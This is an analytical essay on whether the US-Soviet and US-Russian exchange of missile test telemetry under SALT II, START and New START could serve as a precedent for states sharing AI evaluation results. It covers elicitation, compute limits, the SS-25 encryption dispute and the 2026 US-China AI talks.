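# Missile test telemetry exchange as a precedent for sharing AI performance data between states

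## Missile telemetry, AI test results and the three treaties

Missile telemetry consists of measurements that a ballistic missile takes during a test flight and broadcasts by radio. Between 1979 and 2023, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, argued over how much of this data a state should be allowed to hide, and for much of that time they exchanged recordings of it. Unlike weapon counts, the recordings showed how well a weapon performed.

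Governments now have a comparable gap in what they know about artificial intelligence. A state can find out roughly how many advanced chips a rival owns, but the best evidence of what the rival's AI systems can do is in test results held by the rival or by companies on its territory. Those results and the records that explain them are AI performance data. The missile treaties are a precedent because under them two hostile states gave each other measurements from tests of their most destructive weapons. What conditions would have to hold for states to trade AI test results as they once traded telemetry?

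### What a missile broadcasts

A long-range missile flies thousands of kilometres in a test, and most of it burns up, sinks or smashes into the target area. Its builders rarely get the hardware back, so they put instruments on board. According to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the United States and Russia routinely measure things like acceleration, temperatures and when the missile's stages separate. The missile broadcasts these measurements to receivers on land and at sea, and analysts use them to judge its performance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) reports that there are usually 40 to 60 separate channels, and that the measurements also include trajectory, speed, fuel consumption and the release of warheads.

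A state testing a missile can hardly do without its telemetry. The third stage of the Soviet SS-16 missile failed repeatedly in flights in the early 1970s. When the wreckage is out of reach, engineers have little except the readings from a stage's last seconds to help them work out why it failed.

A rival can intercept missile telemetry because a signal strong enough to reach the owner's receivers also reaches anyone else with a clear line of sight to the missile. Soviet test missiles took off from the south-western USSR and landed on the Kamchatka peninsula or in the northern Pacific, and American radars, satellites, ships and aircraft tracked them in flight. The owner can keep others from reading the signal by encrypting it, and the two governments argued about encryption for years.

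By combining channels, as the Federation of American Scientists explained, American analysts could work out quantities that no single channel carried, including the weight of the missile and of its load. The principle is school physics. An accelerometer on board registers the push of the engine. Suppose that it reads 20 metres per second squared at one moment and 40 a little later, while the engine pushes equally hard throughout. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the missile's mass must have halved. If the fuel readings show that the engine burned 10 tonnes in between, the missile had a mass of 20 tonnes at the first moment and 10 at the second. In general, with a₁ and a₂ for the two accelerations and Δm for the fuel burned, the later mass is

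m₂ = Δm · a₁ / (a₂ − a₁).

Subtracting the remaining fuel and the empty stage from the missile's mass gives the mass of the payload. These numbers are invented, and a real analyst has to allow for air resistance and uneven thrust, but they show why a rival would want the fuel and acceleration channels together.

Arms controllers use the term national technical means for the satellites, radars, ships, aircraft and listening posts with which a state observes another state without its help. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, because the systems supply basic intelligence. Inspectors, by contrast, work on the other side's territory and only where a treaty lets them in. In the agreements of the 1970s, the two sides relied mostly on national technical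 means for verification, which means judging from evidence whether the other state kept to an agreed limit. Each promised not to interfere with the other's systems.

### Counting launchers and measuring missiles

The number of large objects is the easiest thing for a treaty to limit. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, are usually fired from silos that satellites can photograph. In declarations attached to the SALT II treaty, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers and the United States declared 1,054, making the Soviet force about a third larger by that count.

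A count of launchers includes each missile once, however many warheads it carries. Some missiles carried one re-entry vehicle, the part that takes a warhead back down through the atmosphere, while others carried several and could send each to a different target. The American Minuteman III had flown with as many as seven re-entry vehicles in tests but was deployed with no more than three. The Soviet RS-20, which the United States called the SS-18, had flown with ten.

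Throw-weight, the useful weight that a missile can send towards its targets, comes closer to measuring what the missile can do. SALT II negotiators defined it as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the penetration aids, such as decoys, that help warheads get past a defence. The Congressional Research Service uses a looser definition that also includes the guidance system and other equipment at the front of the missile. The two definitions would give different figures for the same missile, so anyone who wants to limit a measured quantity must first settle what it includes. Throw-weight mattered because a missile with more of it can carry bigger warheads or more of them, and a state with throw-weight to spare could add warheads without building new silos.

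SALT II also allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight of its load) differed by more than five per cent from that of an existing type. A camera might detect a change in length or diameter, but an analyst needs data from the flight to detect a five per cent change in throw-weight.

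How much this mattered for security was disputed. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that telemetry was only one source among several, that the United States could count missiles and warheads without it, and that the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating on throw-weight. The Federation was more worried about improvements in accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. This suggests that the quantity measured under a treaty may not be the one that matters most.

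### SALT II, START and New START

Three treaties dealt with telemetry. Only two of them ever entered into force.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | United States drops the limits, May 1986 |
| START | 1991 | December 1994 | Expires 5 December 2009 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | Expires 5 February 2026 |

SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by bombers. The limit was to fall to 2,250 from January 1981. Lower limits applied to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and no new ICBM could exceed the throw-weight of the heaviest one already in service. On the declared figures, reaching 2,250 would have required the Soviet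 Union to scrap about 250 of its 2,504 weapons and the United States about 30 of its 2,283. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The United States announced in 1981 that it would not ratify, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, and the Soviet Union did not ratify either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that both states still honoured the terms until 1986, although according to NTI each publicly accused the other of violations in January 1984. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its missile telemetry unless this impeded verification.

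START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, went further by reducing the number of weapons and directly limiting measured performance. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, each side could keep 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers with 6,000 warheads. The combined throw-weight of each side's deployed ICBMs and SLBMs could not exceed 3,600 metric tons seven years after the treaty entered into force. A separate ceiling of 154 applied to heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union had. NTI describes these as ICBMs with a launch-weight above 106 tonnes or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. START also required both sides to broadcast the measurements from almost all their missile tests without encryption, and to hand over recordings and the information needed to read them.

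New START went back to limiting the number of weapons and set no limit on throw-weight. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Under START, every missile of a type had counted as carrying the same number of warheads, and flight tests helped to show how many that type could carry. New START instead required the parties to list the warheads actually mounted on each missile, and inspectors could check one missile during a visit. These limits therefore did not depend on flight data, but the two sides still agreed to exchange recordings from a few launches a year for the sake of openness.

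That exchange stopped in 2023, when Russia suspended its part in the treaty and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, no treaty now caps the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

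### What an AI test measures

The nearest thing in AI to a flight test is an evaluation, a test of an AI system that consists of a set of tasks, a way of running them and a way of scoring them. The system might have to fix bugs in computer programs, with an automatic check that each repaired program works. It might also have to answer biology questions that have an answer key, or break into a practice network. The result is usually a percentage, which means little to anyone who does not know what the tasks were, how they were run and how they were scored.

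A score also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the system's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can include better prompts, tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, more attempts, and sometimes further training on similar tasks. Extra attempts alone can raise a score sharply. If a system solves a task one time in five, and the testers allow ten independent attempts and accept any success, its chance of passing rises from 20 per cent to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Both figures are accurate, so a low score can mean that the system is weak or that the testers put little effort into elicitation.

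Missile negotiators faced a milder form of this problem. A state can test a missile with fewer re-entry vehicles than it could carry, so SALT II based its ceilings on the largest number each type had ever carried in a test. But a missile's lifting power has a limit, which a physicist can estimate. Nobody has an equally reliable way to estimate how much better an AI system would do with another month of work on its tools and prompts.

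Companies hold most AI test results. The firms that build the most capable models test them during development and before release, publish some of the scores and keep the rest private. A few government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, also run tests, often on models that companies have given them early access to. The Soviet and American governments owned the missiles whose data they traded, but a government that wanted to trade AI performance data would often have to get it from a private firm first.

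An AI agreement could rely on counting, as SALT II largely did. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, and trade figures give a rough idea of how many chips a country has bought. These counts help estimate how large a model a state could train and how many copies it could run at once. But the same chips can produce a strong model or a mediocre one, depending on the training data and methods, or they can be used only to run an existing model for customers. Counting models is even less informative, since ten new releases may add nothing to what the best existing system can already do. Test results measure ability directly, provided that the tests are good and the testers make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability.

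The two cases differ most in what a rival can learn without the other state's help. A missile test broadcasts radio signals, which the other side's ships and aircraft could pick up even if the testing state refused to hand over its recordings. An AI evaluation runs inside a data centre and broadcasts nothing. Once a company sells access to a model or publishes it for download, a foreign government can run its own tests. Before then, and for models that are never released, it has only what the owner publishes, what its spies obtain, and the counts.

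## Deciding what the shared data are for

A state that wants another state's AI test results will usually have to ask for them and explain why. The United States asked Moscow for missile telemetry under both START and New START, but for different reasons. Under START, it needed the data to check whether the other side was keeping to the treaty's limits. It could check every New START limit without telemetry, but still wanted the data so that it would be less likely to be surprised by Russian missiles.

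### Telemetry under START and New START

START capped throw-weight, which a satellite photograph cannot show. According to the Congressional Research Service, a flight test revealed a missile's launch-weight and throw-weight, how long its engines burned, and how many times it manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle. The number of releases, real or simulated, helped determine how many warheads the treaty counted for each missile of that type. If a state had deployed 50 missiles of a type counted as carrying ten warheads each, its total would have been 500, and misreading the tests by one warhead would have changed that total by 50.

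START also treated new types of missile differently from existing ones, and the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explains that telling them apart could require launch-weight or throw-weight figures. Any flight might be relevant to one of these rules, so the exchange covered almost all flights.

New START had different limits and therefore needed different evidence.

| What the treaty limited | Treaty | Main evidence |
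|---|---|---|
| Total throw-weight of deployed missiles | START | Telemetry |
| Warheads, at a fixed number for each missile type | START | Telemetry and inspections |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | START | Counts at the factory gate, serial numbers, notice of movements |
| Warheads actually mounted on missiles | New START | Declarations and inspections |
| Missiles, launchers and bombers | New START | Satellites, a shared database, serial numbers and inspections |

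The State Department said at the top of its fact sheet of 8 April 2010 that telemetry was "not needed to verify compliance". Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, said the same at the press conference that announced the treaty. Ellen Tauscher, the Under Secretary of State responsible for arms control, said Washington had always expected the new treaty to include telemetry anyway, as part of confidence building. A confidence-building measure is a step that states take to reduce suspicion, and it need not limit any weapon.

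American intelligence agencies had found the START exchanges useful. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the intelligence value of data from their verification value. A recording may reveal a lot about a rival's missile without helping to determine whether the rival is obeying the treaty.

Russia strongly resisted sharing telemetry under New START. It was developing new missiles, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would be handing over fresh data and getting little back. Under START, the United States could have answered that nobody could check the throw-weight cap without telemetry. New START had no such cap, so the United States had to bargain. It gave up a general ban on encryption, and Russia agreed to share recordings from a few launches a year. In an AI exchange, too, if no limit depends on the results, the state with more to reveal will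 want something in return.

Telemetry was useful for more than verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts agree that it gave each side a better understanding of the other's missiles, which may have eased suspicions and helped both avoid "worst-case" estimates. As a hypothetical example, if a rival has 100 missiles and analysts know only that each carries between four and ten warheads, a cautious planner prepares for 1,000 warheads. If flight data show that each missile can release no more than six, the planner can prepare for 600.

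The "may" is justified because we cannot observe the 1990s without telemetry exchange, and inspectors from each side were also visiting the other's bases in those years. Shared data also reassure a state only when they show a smaller threat than it feared. If the recordings had shown twelve warheads, the planner would have asked for more weapons.

### Checking a limit on AI, or avoiding surprise

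States could use AI performance data in either way. They might agree on a performance limit, such as a ban on deploying any system that passes more than half the tasks in an agreed test of hacking skill, or whose perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts text) falls below a set figure. Test results would then show whether each state was complying. Or they might set no limit and exchange results so that neither is surprised by what the other has built.

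A ceiling demands far more precision. Suppose that testers draw 100 tasks from a much larger pool and the system passes 46 of them. The usual margin of error is roughly

2 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. Here it comes to about ten percentage points. The system's pass rate over the whole pool could plausibly be anything from 36 to 56 per cent, so the two states could argue for ever about whether it exceeds a ceiling of 50. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 10,000 tasks. A state that only wants to avoid surprise can manage with the original hundred. If the rival's previous system passed 20 and the new one passes 46, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

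Adding more tasks does not solve the problem of elicitation. A state subject to a capability ceiling wants a low score and can get one by making little effort to elicit the system's best performance. Even an honest score establishes only a minimum for what the system can do, so the receiving state still needs evidence that the system cannot exceed the ceiling.

A score showing that an AI can do "at least this much" already helps the receiving state avoid surprise, because it stops that state from underestimating its rival. Analysts credit telemetry with preventing overestimates, but such a score does less to prevent those. A planner who fears a rival's AI will not be reassured by a modest score without good reason to believe that the testers tried hard. Reassurance is therefore the harder part of the missile precedent to reproduce.

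The two purposes also call for different schedules. START covered nearly every flight because a single missing test could have hidden something the treaty restricted. The Congressional Research Service expected the data to remain useful for as long as the missiles of the START years stayed in service. AI companies replace their leading models far more often than armies replace missiles, and they can improve an existing model by giving it better tools. A state checking compliance with a ceiling would want results for every model near the limit and new results after each important change, preferably before deployment. A yearly exchange could still reduce surprise, although the figures would be out of date for much of the year.

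The purpose of the exchange also affects how much access it requires. A state checking a ceiling on AI performance has to establish that the model tested is the model in use, and that there is no stronger, untested model on another server. That probably requires some form of inspection inside the other state's data centres. An exchange meant to reduce surprise could start with documents describing the tasks, the method and the scores, and the providing state could choose which models to include. The receiving state would learn less, but the providing state would give away fewer secrets.

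In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also meant catching smaller violations that called for a political response. Both standards allowed for some undetected cheating, which was tolerable for missiles because ten hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance between forces of about 2,000. But a state with one AI model above an agreed performance ceiling can run as many copies as its chips allow. Missing even one violation could therefore matter, which is a strong reason to doubt that states could verify such a ceiling any time soon.

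A treaty that sets a limit must also define what counts toward it. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted, and each side declared its own number. START's inspections and telemetry exchanges were still running at the time, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that even with that information, neither state could verify the other's compliance. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, was not worried, because both states had already decided to make the reductions and had no interest in evading them. An AI treaty that banned "dangerous capabilities" without specifying a test for them would have the same defect, and its parties might have much stronger reasons to cheat.

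### Measuring performance or counting chips

Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by limiting things that they can count, such as chips, data centres or large training runs, in which a developer produces a model by running a huge number of calculations over data. The amount of computation in a training run is approximately

C = N · r · u · t,

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations that each can perform per second, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The answer does not depend on how hard anyone tried to get a good score out of the finished model. An outsider can estimate parts of it from a building's power supply and the published speed of the chips.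 Best of all, a limit on computation applies before the model exists. A test can find a dangerous ability only after somebody has trained a system that has it.

START offers some encouragement here. American officials worried that the Soviet Union might hide spare mobile missiles, which travel on trucks or trains and are hard to count from above. The treaty therefore let each side station monitors outside the other's assembly plants to count the mobile missiles leaving them. Inspectors could check each missile's serial number, the owner had to report its movements between sites, and the treaty prescribed how to destroy it at the end of its life. The Congressional Research Service judged that these rules would not have stopped a determined effort to hide missiles, but made such an effort harder and more likely to be discovered. Advanced AI chips also come from a few factories, and a treaty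 could try to track them from there to the data centres that use them.

Chips are harder to track than missiles in one respect, because a company can use chips located in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A count of the chips in China would miss that rented power. Export records would miss any chips that China makes itself. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, while China tries to develop its own.

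A more basic weakness is that computation is only an indirect measure of ability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year. After three years, a developer who obeys an unchanged limit can train a model that would originally have required eight times the permitted amount. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, so even a treaty based on counting computation would need performance data to show what models trained with a given amount can now do.

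The case for measuring performance directly is that states worry about what an AI system can do and whether it will do it reliably. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, an essay by Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes internationally accepted benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI in national security. One set would examine how models behave in foreign-policy decisions, so that leaders know whether a model tends to recommend escalation. Another would check that AI in early-warning systems works as expected and has safeguards against an accidental launch, because a false alarm could help start a nuclear war. Experts from the interested states would help write the tests.

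Counting chips could not answer these questions. Reynolds, though, is writing mostly about reliability, which gives states different incentives. Neither state gains if a rival's early-warning system mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, so both have some reason to help each other test well. But when the tests measure hacking skill, a high score for one state is a problem for the other. States in a reliability exchange will want to hide their failures, whereas under a ceiling on dangerous abilities they would hide their strong results. Reynolds warns that governments may conceal poorly performing systems to protect their reputations, and that some states may refuse to take part at all to avoid disclosing their capabilities. He proposes finding incentives for joining and relying on repeated dealings between states, which make agreements easier to enforce. That is reasonable, but it leaves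 open what the incentives would be.

START limited both things that could be counted and performance that had to be measured. An AI agreement could instead set binding limits on chips or training runs and have states exchange test results only to build confidence. The results could then be rough, and disputing a score would not mean accusing a state of cheating. The results would still help negotiators see when a limit on computation was out of date. On present evidence, this looks more practical than a ceiling on test scores.

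It does assume that governments want binding limits, and the American government has shown little interest in them. In September 2026 President Trump said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that remains the policy, an exchange of results has to be justified as a confidence-building measure, as the exchange of telemetry was under New START.

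### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began a new round of AI diplomacy in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, reports that the two countries' trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination. They meet often, so the channel is fairly stable, but this arrangement leaves AI safety to people who mainly work on tariffs and export controls.

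Some of the support for the talks in Washington rests on their intelligence value. Former American officials argued in July that talking would give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument is understandable when made to a sceptical American audience, but a Chinese official might reasonably wonder, as the Russians did in 2010, what China would get in exchange.

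On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and that it did not cover chip export controls. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

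Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. The passages otherwise nearly match. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by or in November, and set up a channel to communicate about incidents. Neither passage mentions exchanging test results, and the foreign ministry's statement from May doesn't either.

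An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, but it carries different information from telemetry. A government learns from it that something has gone wrong, whereas test results could show beforehand what a system can do. An incident channel is also much easier to agree on, because a state reveals nothing until there is an incident to report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and they argue for a habit of talking before a crisis. Such talks require no limits and no data, but they could give each side practice in explaining itself to the other, which any later exchange would need.

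Chinese commentary before the November round made similar suggestions. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?") suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It then proposes rules for reporting incidents: which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a state fails to report. Last, it calls for more countries to have a voice. The list does not include an exchange of test results. A shared scale of risk would be a natural starting point for one, though, because two governments that grade risks differently would draw different conclusions from the same score.

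The closest either government has come to the subject is a sentence in a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, in which he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. Each side would explain how it tests models but would not have to disclose what it found. Scores from unfamiliar tests are hard to interpret, so exchanging methods would be a sensible first step towards exchanging results. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day. He said there had been conversations at a technical level, but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

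Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what the phrase meant. A promise about human involvement may be valuable, but nobody can tell from a test score whether a general is keeping it. Leaving the guardrails undefined repeats a defect of the Moscow Treaty, which did not define the warheads it limited.

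It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November round. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as part of it. Five days after that meeting, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still had a caption describing the next round as set for November. Abiri suggests that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

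## Naming what may not be hidden: the SALT II encryption dispute

Once two states know why they want each other's test data, they have to agree on which data neither may hide. The SALT II negotiators never fully agreed on this. The treaty did not require either side to hand over recordings. Each side intercepted the signals from the other's missile tests, and the negotiators argued about how much of those signals the owner could encrypt. They settled on a rule that allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but did not specify how to determine whether it did. By 1986, President Reagan was citing Soviet encryption among the violations that led him to abandon the treaty's limits.

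### The coded tests of 1978

For several years the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations forbade American negotiators to mention telemetry because secret intelligence capabilities were at stake, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The negotiators had to press for limits on "deliberate concealment" without naming what they most wanted the Soviet Union to stop concealing. Eventually a Soviet negotiator mentioned telemetry, which opened up the discussion.

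In July 1977 Carter's senior advisers decided to push for a ban on every form of telemetry denial. The ban would have covered encryption and encapsulation, in which the tester records the data in a recoverable capsule instead of broadcasting them. Stansfield Turner, the head of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to propose it to Moscow yet, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

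The Soviet Union had been encoding some telemetry channels since the mid-1970s. On 29 July 1978 it heavily encrypted the data from a test of the SS-18, its largest missile. American negotiators tried that autumn to get a ban on such encoding and failed. When Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva that December, the July tests were perhaps their most difficult problem, according to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*. On 21 December, during the talks, the Soviet Union heavily encrypted another SS-18 test. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these were the first tests in which Moscow encoded information that would help the United States determine throw-weight and the characteristics of re-entry vehicles.

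Vance described the talks in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978), which he sent on 22 December. As he understood it, Gromyko had accepted that the two sides could agree on a principle against denying telemetry in ways that impede verification. Gromyko added that disputes could go to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms treaties. But he had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, under which encrypting it could never violate the principle.

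Vance tried again the next day. He told Gromyko that repeating the 29 July encryption would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him, according to the *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), and promised to recommend the language to the Politburo. Carter wrote in the corner of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

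Washington wanted firmer evidence of Soviet acceptance than a minister's silence. It told Moscow in January that the encoding on 21 December was an example of what the new provision would ban. Moscow had not replied by the end of the month, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). Some American officials accused Turner of exaggerating the importance of telemetry and endangering the treaty. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, accepted a note in which Vance wrote that SALT should ban encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21". But the Soviet government still refused to acknowledge directly that such encryption would violate the treaty.

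### A rule without a list

Article XV of the SALT II treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". An agreed statement defined these measures circularly, as measures taken deliberately to hinder or impede verification.

The article's second common understanding, a note attached to the treaty, applied this rule to telemetry. Each state could transmit its test data by various methods, including encryption, but neither could deliberately deny the other telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Because the text gave encryption only as an example of denial, the rule also covered capsules.

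The negotiators could be specific when they wanted to be. In July 1978 Vance asked that each side state how many re-entry vehicles it had tested on each existing type of missile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The signed treaty lists these numbers, including four for the Soviet RS-16 and six for the RS-18. It contains no similar list of throw-weights or of the measurements that a state had to leave readable.

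At the Vienna summit in June 1979, where Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, the Soviet side came closer to a concession. According to the Carter administration, it said that "there must be no encryption of information involving parameters covered by the Treaty". The Senate staff report on SALT II treated this as an apparent admission that hiding some parameters would impede verification. But the staff also found that there were "no agreed criteria" for determining when hiding them would do so.

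Both governments had reasons to leave the rule vague. *Salt Shakers* (Miller, 1985) argued that each wanted to protect its own right to encrypt, and that negotiating anything more specific would have meant disclosing American intelligence capabilities. The United States had itself encrypted telemetry from some shorter-range missiles and from one single-warhead ICBM. It had also used capsules to collect data during re-entry, when extreme heat makes radio transmission impossible. The CIA had wanted a complete ban on encryption, but Paul Warnke, one of the chief American negotiators, was comfortable with the ambiguity because he expected the United States to notice quickly if the Soviet Union was hiding something important, and the commission to deal with it.

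The signed treaty limited throw-weight, launch-weight and the weight of re-entry vehicles, and flight data were important evidence for all three. But nobody had written down which measurements an analyst would need to check those limits. A member of the American team, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the arrangement a "Catch 22", complaining that the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions and then refused to include the provisions that the Americans wanted. This complaint goes too far, given the limits that the treaty did include.

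### The SS-25 and the five per cent rule

The Soviet Union began encrypting much more of its telemetry around 1981. Ralph Earle, who led the American team at the end of the SALT II talks, told the Washington Post that in his "subjective view" Moscow did this because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. Moscow was also starting to test a new generation of missiles, so it had more to hide. The exact share of telemetry encrypted was classified, but the Federation of American Scientists found reports ranging from 30 to 98 per cent.

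Such percentages are a poor guide to whether encryption impeded verification. If a missile broadcasts on 50 channels and analysts can work out its throw-weight from three of them, a state could encrypt the other 47, or 94 per cent of the total, without hiding the throw-weight. Encrypting only those three, or 6 per cent, would hide it completely.

A new Soviet missile, the SS-25, turned this into a serious quarrel. American officials had expected the limit of one new type of ICBM to force Moscow to choose between a missile with several warheads and a new single-warhead missile. But Moscow began testing the SS-24, which carried several warheads, in October 1982 and declared it the permitted new type, then in February 1983 tested the single-warhead SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the 1960s SS-13. A modernised missile had to keep the same number of stages and type of fuel,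 and stay within five per cent of the old one's dimensions and weights. The negotiators had chosen five per cent because they thought smaller changes would be hard to detect from photographs and remote monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy this rule demanded. A rocket engine's thrust is approximately the mass of fuel it burns each second multiplied by the speed of its exhaust. Suppose that the last stage of a missile burns 50 kilograms a second and that its exhaust leaves at 2,800 metres per second. The thrust is then 140,000 newtons, or 140 kN. Just before the fuel runs out, an accelerometer on board reads 40 metres per second squared. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration gives a mass of 3,500 kilograms. The empty stage accounts for 1,000 of these, so the throw-weight is 2,500 kilograms. With f for the fuel burned each second, v for the exhaust speed, a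 for the acceleration and s for the mass of the empty stage, the calculation is

throw-weight = f · v / a − s.

The rule allowed a missile's throw-weight to change by 5 per cent, which is 125 kilograms for a throw-weight of 2,500 kilograms. A 4 per cent error in the acceleration reading shifts the calculated mass of 3,500 kilograms by about 140 kilograms. Because the analyst subtracts a fixed 1,000 kilograms for the empty stage, the whole error carries over to the throw-weight. An unchanged missile could therefore look like a new type, or a new type could pass as unchanged. If encryption hides the accelerometer channel and analysts can only estimate the acceleration to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty grows to about 350 kilograms, nearly three times the allowed change.

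The United States had to compare the SS-25 with the SS-13 using poor data on both. It had never obtained complete figures for the launch-weight and throw-weight of the SS-13, which the Soviet Union had tested in the mid-1960s and deployed in small numbers. The SS-25 had flown only four or five times by March 1984, and much of its telemetry was encrypted. American surveillance ships near the impact area were reportedly out of action for at least one flight. In March 1983 Reagan conceded that it was "difficult to establish and have hard and fast evidence" of a violation.

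American officials later became more confident. The Washington Post reported in June 1986 that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the throw-weight of the SS-25 at 50 per cent above that of the SS-13. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. For him to be right, the true difference had to be no more than five per cent. Overestimating the SS-25 by 20 per cent and underestimating the SS-13 by 16 per cent would have been enough, since

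1.05 × 1.20 / 0.84 = 1.5.

Those are large errors, and the American claim looks more likely. But such errors were possible, given how little the United States knew about the SS-13. If the treaty had recorded the throw-weight of each existing missile, as it recorded the number of re-entry vehicles, the two governments would have had only one unknown to argue about.

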